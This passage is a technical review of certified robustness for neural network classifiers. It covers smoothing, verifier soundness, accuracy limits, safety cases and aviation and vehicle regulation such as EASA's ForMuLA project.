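The usual remedy for corruptions is to train on altered pictures. Sun and colleagues combined this with smoothing. Their method, FourierMix, randomly changes the strength and position of the wave patterns that make up a training picture. They compared it with AugMix, an established method that blends several altered versions of a picture. They also added a consistency loss, which penalises the network for giving different answers to noisy copies of the same picture.

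| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, corrupted | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 0.461 | 0.363 | 0.600 | 0.256 |
| Noise and consistency loss | 0.535 | 0.439 | 0.736 | 0.395 |
| AugMix and consistency loss | 0.518 | 0.430 | 0.717 | 0.391 |
| FourierMix and consistency loss | 0.522 | 0.444 | 0.751 | 0.399 |

The consistency loss accounts for nearly all of the gain, and altering the images adds little on ImageNet. A stricter version of the loss raised FourierMix's result on corrupted CIFAR-10 images to 0.460. Even the best method loses almost half of its average radius on ImageNet when the images are corrupted.

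Training on alterations also helps most against faults that resemble them. AutoAugment, another method of altering training pictures, raised the average radius on CIFAR-10-C from 0.363 to 0.372, but lowered it from 0.314 to 0.304 on a second set of corruptions. Sun and colleagues suspect that AutoAugment's alterations overlap with the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. *MNIST-C* (2019) reports an extreme case, in which training on all 31 corruptions raised mean accuracy to 98.0%, and warns that such a score greatly overestimates robustness to anything new. In the camera experiments by Baek and colleagues, training with digital distortions improved accuracy on digital distortions but not on real photos.

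Some methods try to certify robustness to the corruption itself. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) trains a generator on pairs of clean and corrupted images, so that changing the generator's internal code changes the corruption. Smoothing then adds noise to the code instead of the pixels. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, this reached 92.5% accuracy, about two percentage points better than the best method without certificates. More noise allowed larger certified radii but lowered clean accuracy. *GSmooth* (2022), which smooths over transformations such as zoom blur, reports improvements on most of the CIFAR-10-C corruptions it tested. These certificates cover only changes that the generator or the formula can produce, so they don't cover a scratch unlike anything in the training data.

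Denoising reduces the noise in an image before the classifier receives it. The simplest method averages successive frames, which divides independent noise by the square root of the number of frames. Reducing the noise in a 224 × 224 image from a length of 3.9 to the certified radius of 0.14 would take about 750 frames of a motionless scene, or 25 seconds of video. A neural denoiser needs only one frame because it has learned what images usually look like. But it can also erase a small object or add false detail, and there is generally no proven limit on its error. A certificate for the classifier alone therefore does not cover the denoised image. Smoothing avoids this problem by certifying the denoiser and classifier together.

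Certified defenses may be unnecessary against ordinary sensor noise if the classifier has trained on similar noise. For example, the CIFAR-10 networks of Ford and colleagues lost very little accuracy under mild noise. Training on varied pictures helps somewhat against fog, but a denoiser built for random noise doesn't, because fog contains no such noise to remove. Neither approach guarantees a limit on the effect of an unfamiliar fault, and a certificate does so only for faults within the set it covers.

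### The cost in accuracy

Certified networks trade clean accuracy for their guarantees. On CIFAR-10, networks certified at a radius of 8/255 have a clean accuracy of about 57%, compared with about 95% for ordinary networks. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) cites several results that suggest an inherent trade-off in smoothed models too. Running a verifier on an existing network does not reduce its accuracy, but the verifier can often certify very little about an ordinary network.

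In *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, Zhang and Sun (2024) argue that part of this loss in accuracy is unavoidable. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve on a task, and it is above zero whenever the same input can belong to different classes. If a blurry picture shows a cat 80% of the time and a dog 20%, the best answer is "cat", which is wrong 20% of the time.

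Requiring stability increases this minimum. Suppose a machine counts as overheated above 80 °C, and a classifier must give the same answer despite any sensor error of up to 1 °C. It cannot be certified for readings within 1 °C of its threshold. If readings are spread evenly and 4% of them lie between 79 and 81 °C, certified accuracy cannot exceed 96%, although a classifier without this requirement could be 100% accurate.

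For images, Zhang and Sun spread each class's distribution over the neighbourhood that the certificate has to cover, which makes the classes overlap more. They then count every input near a class boundary against certified accuracy, along with the unavoidable errors farther away. This limits certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 to at most 67.49% at a radius of 2/255. The best published result rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023, which is consistent with that limit.

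The calculation requires the true distribution of the data. Zhang and Sun knew it for an artificial data set of two interlocking half-moons, where the limit was 85.72% and a trained network reached 84.24%. The distribution of CIFAR-10 images is unknown, so Zhang and Sun estimated it by placing a small bump of probability around each sample. Such estimates are unreliable in 3,072 dimensions, and bumps that are too wide can make separate classes overlap.

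Critics of such limits object that the classes in real data sets are well separated, so an accurate and stable classifier should be possible. Zhang and Sun answer that photography and compression destroy information, and that human annotators gave uncertain labels to more than a third of CIFAR-10 images. The Bayes error is therefore not zero, but they estimate it at only 3 to 5% for the two image sets they studied, while their limits imply a loss of 25 to 33%. Most of the loss thus comes from the step that relies on the estimated distribution.

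Later results also cast doubt on the exact limit of 67.49%. Kaulen's standard network has a certified accuracy of 66.0% at the same radius, with another 6.6% of pictures unsettled. If a quarter of those are stable, its true accuracy under perturbation exceeds the limit. Brau and colleagues report that the best networks without certificates classify 74% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly under attack. If that figure refers to the usual radius of 8/255, either the attacks miss many harmful perturbations or the limit is too low. Some limit of this kind surely exists, especially for quantities with a threshold, but 67.49% is an estimate rather than a proven limit for CIFAR-10.

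### When a less accurate model is safer

A certified model can still be the safer choice if faults are common enough. Suppose a share q of pictures has a fault that changes no value by more than two grey levels. An ordinary network is wrong on about 5% of clean pictures, and let us assume that the fault misleads it every time. Kaulen's standard network is wrong on 16.5% of clean pictures and on at most 34% of faulty ones. Their overall error rates in per cent are

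ordinary network: 5 + 95q

certified network: at most 16.5 + 17.5q

Even if a fault always misleads the ordinary network, the certified network makes fewer mistakes only when q, the share of pictures the fault affects, exceeds about 0.15. Few sensors in service should fail that often.

However, this comparison treats all mistakes as equally harmful. A persistent fault can mislead a network for many frames in a row and get past a majority vote, while some ordinary mistakes last only a frame or two. A parking robot or an industrial press can also stop safely whenever an answer has no certificate, which an aircraft in flight or a car on a motorway can't easily do. For machines that can stop, the less accurate model causes more stops, which may be acceptable, but its certified answers can still be wrong.

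The developer can also keep the accurate network and use the certified one as a check, so that the system acts only when both agree. If the certified network's answer is correct and has a certificate, a fault within the certified radius cannot cause a wrong action. The system needs a fallback for when the two networks disagree, which would happen often at these accuracies.

### Equal accuracy, unequal certificates

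Two networks with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how many of their answers a verifier can certify. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks on handwritten digits. The networks differed only in the random seed, the number that determines their initial weights and other random choices in training. All ten reached about 99.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. Le and Cao then ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on the same 100 pictures for every network, with up to five minutes per picture.

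At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.007, the verifier certified 54.3% of the pictures on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points. The best and worst networks were about 83 points apart. Le and Cao repeated the experiment on frost detection, using pictures of the Martian surface from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. There the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 11.8 points, depending on the radius.

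The figure of 28.9 points exaggerates how much the networks differ. The average certified share fell from 81.6% at a radius of 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, or about 30 points for each step of 0.001. A network whose radii are a seventh larger than another's can therefore have a far higher certified share at 0.007. The radii are also tiny compared with the 0.1 or 0.3 that developers of certified networks for these digits usually aim for. Le and Cao used ordinary training, which does nothing to enlarge the radii, so certified training may well produce more uniform results.

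They also compared the variation with the gains claimed in eleven papers on certified robustness, none of which reported confidence intervals. The largest gains ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 percentage points, all less than the highest standard deviation on either task. This is a good reason to distrust small improvements measured on a single training run, but it does not show that the eleven papers are wrong, because most of their methods train networks quite differently.

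Le and Cao reject training several networks and keeping the one with the most certificates, because they consider this tuning on the test data. To check whether a seed that does well on some pictures also does well on others, they split the 100 pictures into two halves and compared the networks' results. The correlation was at least 0.97 for the digits but as low as 0.31 for Mars. The small sample may partly explain the weak correlation, because with 50 pictures, chance alone can shift a percentage by about seven points.

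The developer of a safety-critical system can reasonably select the best of several trained networks if they then test it on images that weren't used to select it. A certificate applies to one particular set of weights, so its validity doesn't depend on how networks trained from other seeds turned out. But every retraining produces a new network, whose certificates may be worse even if its accuracy is unchanged.

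### A neural interface with a useless bound

A neural interface translates brain signals into commands, for example for a prosthesis. In *When Certificates Fail*, Bindra (2026) tested networks that use signals from scalp electrodes to identify which of four movements a person is imagining. The main network, EEGNet, averaged 59.4% accuracy across nine people, compared with 25% for guessing.

The study multiplied the Lipschitz constants of the network's layers to get an upper bound L on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. It then checked whether perturbations of size ε changed the network's scores by at most Lε. This held for every person and every ε, but worst-case perturbations of size 0.25 still lowered accuracy by 25.7 percentage points.

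The check could fail only through a mistake in the calculation, because the inequality is a theorem. It limits how far the scores can move but does not guarantee that the winning class stays the same. Bindra also applied the proper rule, which requires the margin to exceed √2·Lε, and it certified no answers for any ε above zero. Presenting the first check as evidence of safety would therefore have been a mistake. Networks designed with a Lipschitz constant of 1 largely avoid such loose bounds, but EEGNet is not one of them.

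Bindra also simulated plausible electrode faults. Bindra first scaled the signals to a standard size, so noise of 0.1 is about a tenth of the signal's variation.

| Change to the signal | Loss of accuracy, percentage points | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, 0.1 | 2.7 | 16% |
| Gaussian noise, 0.25 | 16.2 | 47% |
| Missing channels, 0.1 | 15.6 | 42% |
| Amplitude multiplied by 0.75 | 11.3 | 37% |
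| Amplitude multiplied by 1.25 | 5.7 | 27% |
| Delay of 8 samples | 0.6 | 5% |

The weakest noise changed one answer in six but lowered accuracy by less than three points, because some wrong answers became right and others changed to a different wrong class. A user would notice this instability, which can occur without an attacker. The bound on the scores did not reveal it.

### Rounding and program errors

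Single-precision arithmetic, which many networks use, keeps only about seven significant digits. If the true lower bound on a margin is slightly below zero and rounding pushes it above, the program issues a false certificate.

Jin and colleagues showed that subtracting a small safety allowance from every radius does not reliably prevent false certificates. The size of the rounding error depends on the number of inputs and operations, and in some cases they found false certificates even after subtracting 0.1. They recommend interval arithmetic with outward rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. With three decimals, for example, the program stores two thirds as the range from 0.666 to 0.667. The true result always lies within the computed range, so a radius based on the lower end of that range is safe.

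Randomised smoothing can certify too large a radius because the sum of a pixel value and random noise can retain traces of the original value in its last digits. A base classifier that responded to these traces would give the same answer on every noisy copy of one picture and a different answer on copies of a nearly identical picture. Voráček and Hein (2022) built such a classifier in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics*. Smoothing certified a radius of 1.26 around an input, although another input about 0.8 away had a different class.

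Voráček and Hein designed this classifier to fail, and nobody would expect an ordinary network to behave like it. But the smoothing guarantee is supposed to hold for any base classifier, so the example disproves the guarantee as programs normally compute it. Their repair rounds the noisy copies to whole grey levels and draws the rounded noise directly from random bits, which removes the traces. It takes essentially the same time as the usual method and certified as much for the standard classifiers they tested. They expect much smaller problems in networks with limited sensitivity, because such networks hardly amplify rounding errors and a program can track the errors as it runs.

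Programming mistakes can be worse than rounding errors because they can make the result wrong by any amount. Le and Cao cite a benchmark by Manino and colleagues (2025) on which 3% of the verifiers' verdicts were incorrect. One safeguard is to have the verifier output a proof that a much smaller, independent program can check. Another is a formally verified certifier, whose developers prove that the program never outputs too large a radius and have a proof checker confirm every step. That proof has to account for the computer's rounding, since a proof about exact numbers would not rule out rounding errors.

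The computer in the vehicle may also calculate differently from the one used for certification. The organisers of the 2025 verification competition found that the same query could give different results on different hardware because of rounding. Chips in vehicles and medical devices often use half precision or whole numbers to save energy. Voráček and Hein put rounding errors at about 10⁻⁴ for half precision and 10⁻⁸ for single precision. A certificate for the network on the developer's computer therefore does not automatically hold for the version in the device, which needs its own certificate or a proven limit on the difference between the two.

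## Certificates as evidence in safety approval

An approval authority judges a whole product, such as an aircraft or a medical scanner, and the developer has to show that it is acceptably safe for a stated use. In many industries the developer does this with a safety case, a structured argument in which evidence supports each claim. A certificate can serve as evidence for one claim, that sensor error within a known limit won't change the classifier's answer.

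### Why the usual software evidence falls short

Under DO-178C, the aviation software standard, developers trace code back to written requirements and show that their tests have exercised the program's structure. How much they must show depends on the harm a failure could do. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and level D for software whose failure would have only minor effects.

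Cofer (2023), an engineer at the aerospace supplier Collins Aerospace, explains in the talk *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* why neither test coverage nor traceability to requirements works as evidence for neural networks. A network performs the same multiplications and additions on every input, so a few tests cover nearly all of its code but reveal little about its behaviour. No one can trace a single weight to a requirement either. Delseny and colleagues say the difference arises because ordinary software gets its behaviour from instructions, while machine learning gets it from data. Khlaaf and Ryan, in *Verification of the learned model*, explain why this matters for formal methods, which traditionally assume that engineers can determine what a system does through its design. The design of a learning system determines how it learns, but not what it learns.

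Aviation authorities are used to proofs, and DO-333, a 2011 supplement to DO-178C, sets out how formal methods can replace some tests of ordinary software. But those proofs show that a program meets a written requirement, and nobody can write a requirement that defines "pedestrian" in pixel values. A stability requirement doesn't need such a definition, which is probably one reason why so much research concentrates on stability.

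The word "robustness" can mean different things in aviation and machine learning. In Cofer's account of the planned aviation standard, stability concerns small disturbances around the training data, generalisation concerns new inputs between the training points, and robustness concerns inputs near the edge of the conditions the system was built for. In these terms, a machine-learning robustness certificate is evidence of stability, and generalisation and robustness need separate evidence.

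### The argument and its weak points

The case for using a certificate has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The sensor's specification limits the input error.
2. Tests sample only some of the errors within that limit.
3. A proof covers all of them.
4. The proof therefore supports the claim that sensor error will not change the answer.

The first premise is the weakest. Specifications often give a standard deviation, or a limit of three standard deviations, but Gaussian noise eventually exceeds any limit. If a machine takes ten readings a second from each of five sensors, at least one reading will be more than three standard deviations off about every 7.5 seconds. With a limit of six standard deviations, this happens only about every four months, but the certificate then has to cover twice the error. Specifications also describe healthy sensors, not ones with a scratched lens or a loose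 contact. A monitor can make the premise defensible by weakening it to the claim that either the error is within the limit or the monitor has raised an alarm. The safety case then needs evidence that the monitor works, which is hard to provide for a slow drift that never leaves the normal range.

The second premise is true, but for random noise it matters less than it seems to. Noise tests can already put an upper bound on the probability of a flip, and an error that almost never occurs may not be worth a proof. The premise matters more for faults with a fixed pattern, because a sensor that produces one of the untested errors may go on producing it in every frame. Developers can also search for harmful errors instead of sampling at random. *NN Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (2024) notes that such searches can find counterexamples but cannot guarantee that none exist.

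The third premise holds only for the errors in the stated set, at the inputs the developer checked, and for the version of the network that the verifier analysed. It also depends on the verifier being sound. In aviation, a developer who uses a tool's output in place of a test may first have to qualify the tool, which means showing that it can be trusted for that purpose. If the verifier outputs a checkable proof, the developer should need to qualify only the proof checker.

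Even if all three premises hold, it follows only that the classifier's answer is stable, not that the system is safe. A stable answer may still be wrong, and the system may respond dangerously to a correct one. The table shows where the certificate fits among the claims that a safety case for a classifier typically needs.

| Claim | Main evidence | Contribution of a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| The data represent the conditions of use | analysis of the data set | none |
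| Answers to new inputs are usually correct | tests on independent data | none by itself |
| Input error stays within a limit | sensor specification, calibration, monitors | none, though it shows how strict the limit has to be |
| Error within the limit does not change the answer | noise tests or certificates | a proof at each input checked |
| The device runs the network that was analysed | tests on the device | none until repeated for the device's version |
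| A wrong answer does not lead to harm | redundancy, fallbacks, system tests | sometimes a guaranteed range for the controller |

In their white paper, Delseny and colleagues list the main challenges as robustness, probabilistic assessment, resilience, specifiability, data quality and representativeness, explainability, and verifiability. A certificate addresses robustness and part of verifiability. They also think that new standards have to come from machine learning practice, with data scientists and software engineers writing them together, as experts in aviation and railways did for the existing ones.

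### Thirty million clean tests

If a classifier fails with probability p on each decision, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the result is

p ≈ 3/n

A developer needs about 30 million tests without a failure to show that a classifier fails on fewer than one decision in ten million. One failure raises the number of tests needed to 47 million.

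How long this takes depends on which tests count as independent. Successive camera frames show almost the same scene, so testing on them is close to repeating one test. The last column of the table is based on the optimistic assumption that a vehicle meets a new situation every ten seconds.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | If every frame counts (30 a second) | If only a new scene counts |
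|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100 seconds | 8 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 2.8 hours | 35 days |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 12 days | 9.5 years |

At 30 decisions a second, a failure rate of one in ten million allows a wrong answer about every 93 hours, so it is not a strict target. For catastrophic failures of large aircraft, authorities expect a rate below about one in a billion flight hours. Showing that by testing alone would take three billion hours without such a failure, or 342 years for a thousand aircraft flying continuously. No one attempts this, so the developer has to rely on redundancy and monitors to keep most wrong answers from doing harm, and on arguments about the design for the rest.

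A proof covers infinitely many inputs at once, which removes the doubt about noise within each tested situation, but this arithmetic still limits what we can conclude about new situations. Suppose a developer collects 10,000 independent situations, and the network's answer is correct and certified by a verifier in every one. By the same formula, we can be 95% confident that at most 0.03% of new situations would lack a correct, certified answer. If the developer had instead tested a thousand noisy copies of each situation, the formula would give the same 0.03%, because the ten million test runs would still cover only 10,000 independent situations.

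Reaching one in ten million would take 30 million situations, each with its own proof. At two seconds per proof, the computing would take just under two years on one machine, and a developer can spread it over many. Collecting and labelling 30 million independent situations would take much more work.

### The space between the test points

Could the developer place certificates so densely that they leave no gaps? For a network with few inputs, yes. If every input runs from 0 to 1 and each certificate covers an error of 0.05 in either direction, ten certificates cover the range of one input, and 10ᵈ cover all combinations of d inputs. Five inputs need 100,000 certificates, or about 56 hours at two seconds each. With 400 inputs the number is 10⁴⁰⁰. (In practice a verifier would check larger regions where it can, as for ACAS Xu, but the growth with d remains.)

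Cofer thinks developers could get networks with a small number of well-defined scalar sensor inputs approved for functions up to level A, provided they justify the absence of unintended behaviour. They could do this with formal methods, traditional mathematical reasoning, or extremely dense training and test data, so proof is only one option even for the most critical software. For level D, he suggests treating the network as a black box and testing it against its requirements, with some added information about the data and design. He thinks large vision networks can't yet meet the stricter objectives by any method.

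Checking whole regions can also find faults that nobody was looking for. Cofer describes how he and two colleagues used the verifier Marabou to analyse a Boeing neural network for collision avoidance. As intended, the network always turned the aircraft away from another flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. But it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance.

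Such regions still cover only selected properties. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) observes that nobody has used formal methods to show that a network agrees with its intended policy over an entire discretised input space. Clavière, of Collins Aerospace, attempts to close this gap in *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods*, with a method that bounds a network's error on unseen inputs mathematically rather than statistically. Such a bound would be more useful in a safety case than a certificate of stability, because it limits how far the output can be from the correct one.

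### ForMuLA: a bearing-life network

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace tried out formal methods on an industrial neural network in a project called ForMuLA (Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance), which ended with a report in April 2023. "Learning assurance" is EASA's term for the evidence that a developer has trained and checked a model properly.

The deep convolutional network estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. It takes in indicators of a bearing's condition over a window of time and outputs a single number. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, maintenance staff use the output on the ground. The estimate does not steer the aircraft, but an error could lead staff to replace a bearing unnecessarily or miss a needed replacement.

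The project used statistical methods to check the quality of the data and formal methods to check the behaviour of the network. According to Cofer, it verified stability, robustness and monotonicity, and assessed how well the tools scaled. Since the output is a number, stability needs a tolerance. If the network estimates 100 hours and the developer accepts a change of 10 hours, the verifier has to prove that the output stays between 90 and 110 for every permitted error in the inputs. Monotonicity means that the output changes in the direction engineers expect from what they know about wear. If an indicator of damage rises faster within the time window, the estimated life should not get longer.

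Collins also submitted this use case to the annual verification competition. Ladner and colleagues give the sizes of the changes in that version, which may differ from those in the ForMuLA report.

| Property | What the verifier has to prove | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | the estimate stays within its tolerance | 5 to 40% on 2 to 16 inputs |
| Monotonicity | the estimate moves in the right direction | shifts of 5 to 20% |
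| If-then | the estimate lies in an expected range | whole ranges of inputs, of varying width |

The first two properties apply around a given data point. The third is closer to an ordinary software requirement, because it relates a range of inputs to a range of outputs.

*Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2023) describes how four Collins engineers verified a neural network estimator. The requirements apply to all inputs, but the tools could handle only small regions, so the engineers replaced each requirement with local properties at the points of the test data set. They wrote these properties as linear constraints. They then used abstract interpretation, a family of methods that includes interval bounds, to try to prove each property, and simulation to look for counterexamples. If neither succeeds, the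 property remains unresolved.

EASA concluded that the project had provided concrete evidence of how formal methods can help verify stability, robustness and intended behaviour. In its summary, EASA names scalability as the main obstacle and calls for more research on models with many inputs, but does not report the number of proofs or timeouts or recommend a particular tool.

The tools have improved since then, and in the 2026 competition they settled every query about the Collins networks. Time is therefore no longer the limit for networks of this size, at least on those queries. An engineer still has to judge whether the 17 counterexamples they found matter, because a failure under a 40% change has little bearing on a sensor that is accurate to 2%, while a failure under a 5% change might be relevant.

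A larger gap in the argument is that the requirement covers all inputs, but the local properties are checked only at the test points. Kirov and colleagues acknowledge that they have neither tested how well the local properties stand in for the global requirement nor derived a limit on the difference, and they leave both to future work. By the formula above, 1,000 test points that all passed would show only that fewer than 0.3% of similar new inputs fail. Even that would require the points to be independent, and readings taken a minute apart from the same bearing are not.

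ForMuLA is also a limited precedent because it concerned a maintenance tool. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026) explains that airlines can get credit for health monitoring in their maintenance programmes, but only for tasks that do not affect safety, and that standards for assuring the software behind it are still being written. ForMuLA shows that an authority is willing to look at proofs about a neural network, but not that any authority has accepted such a proof in place of tests for a safety-critical function.

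EASA used the results in a larger research project, MLEAP, which a consortium of Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis completed in 2024. In *MLEAP Final Report*, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues studied speech recognition for air traffic control, visual inspection for aircraft damage, and collision avoidance. The targets were a word error rate of 10% for the speech system and an accuracy of 95% for the inspection system. A system that just meets either target has an error rate so far above one in ten million that a proof of stability could do little to make it safe without a human check.

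### What the rules ask for

None of the main rules and standards for safety-critical machine learning requires a formal proof of stability from every developer.

| Document | Status in late 2026 | Formal proof |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper on machine learning | Issue 2 published in 2024, Issue 3 out for comment | allowed, as a possible means of compliance |
| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 (aviation) | in development | allowed under the planned approach |
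| ISO/IEC 24029-2 (neural networks in general) | published in 2023 | the subject of the standard, which is voluntary |
| ISO 21448 (road vehicles) | published in 2022 | allowed |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (road vehicles) | published in 2024 | allowed |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | law, with duties from December 2027 or August 2028 | allowed |
| US guidance on medical devices | draft of January 2025 | allowed |

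EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* covers systems that assist people and systems that work with them under human oversight. Its objectives include verifying that a trained model is stable and robust, and in joint work EASA and Collins identified formal methods as one efficient way to meet them. The guidance is not law, but EASA has begun to turn it into rules and opened a consultation on its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. Issue 3 of the guidance was open for comments by June 2026, according to ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026), slides from a project on Linux in safety-critical systems.

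A joint committee of the American body SAE and the European body EUROCAE is writing a standard known as both ARP6983 and ED-324. In a 2026 conference talk, *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, Kirov described it as still under development. In Cofer's outline of the draft process, developers provide evidence that the trained model generalises and is stable and robust, then evidence that the version on the aircraft's hardware preserves those properties. The second step matters for certificates because rounding on a different chip can invalidate them.

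Paul, Prince and colleagues wrote a 2026 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on a different approach, called Overarching Properties. The developer argues that the finished system has three properties, rather than following a fixed list of activities. The properties are that the specification captures what people want from the system (intent), that the system meets the specification under foreseeable conditions (correctness), and that anything extra in the system does no unacceptable harm (innocuity). The report applies this approach to a system that uses machine learning to help align an aircraft with the runway. A certificate would fit best under correctness, as evidence that foreseeable sensor error does not change the output.

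ISO/IEC 24029-2 is the most directly relevant standard because it describes how to choose and apply formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. It explains how to carry out a proof but does not set how large an input error the proof must cover, which depends on the application. An authority or a customer could make the standard binding by citing it in a rule or a contract.

For road vehicles, ISO 21448 addresses hazards that arise without any component failing, such as a camera blinded by low sun. The developer has to identify the conditions that trigger these hazards and show that the remaining risk is acceptable in both known and undiscovered scenarios. ISO/PAS 8800 adds a safety process for AI in vehicles, which covers the data and includes an assurance argument. A certificate is admissible as evidence under both, but certificates computed at test points do not cover the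 undiscovered scenarios.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. It mentions redundancy and fail-safe plans for achieving robustness, and leaves the method of proof to the developer. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as safety components of critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. Article 15 does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, but the EU has to take the article's requirements into account when it writes new rules for those industries.

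The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance on AI in medical devices recommends what manufacturers should include in an application, such as a description of the data, tests of performance across groups of patients, and plans for monitoring the device in use. Such guidance is not binding. A manufacturer could submit a certificate for a scanner's classifier, but would still need clinical evidence that the classifier's answers are right.
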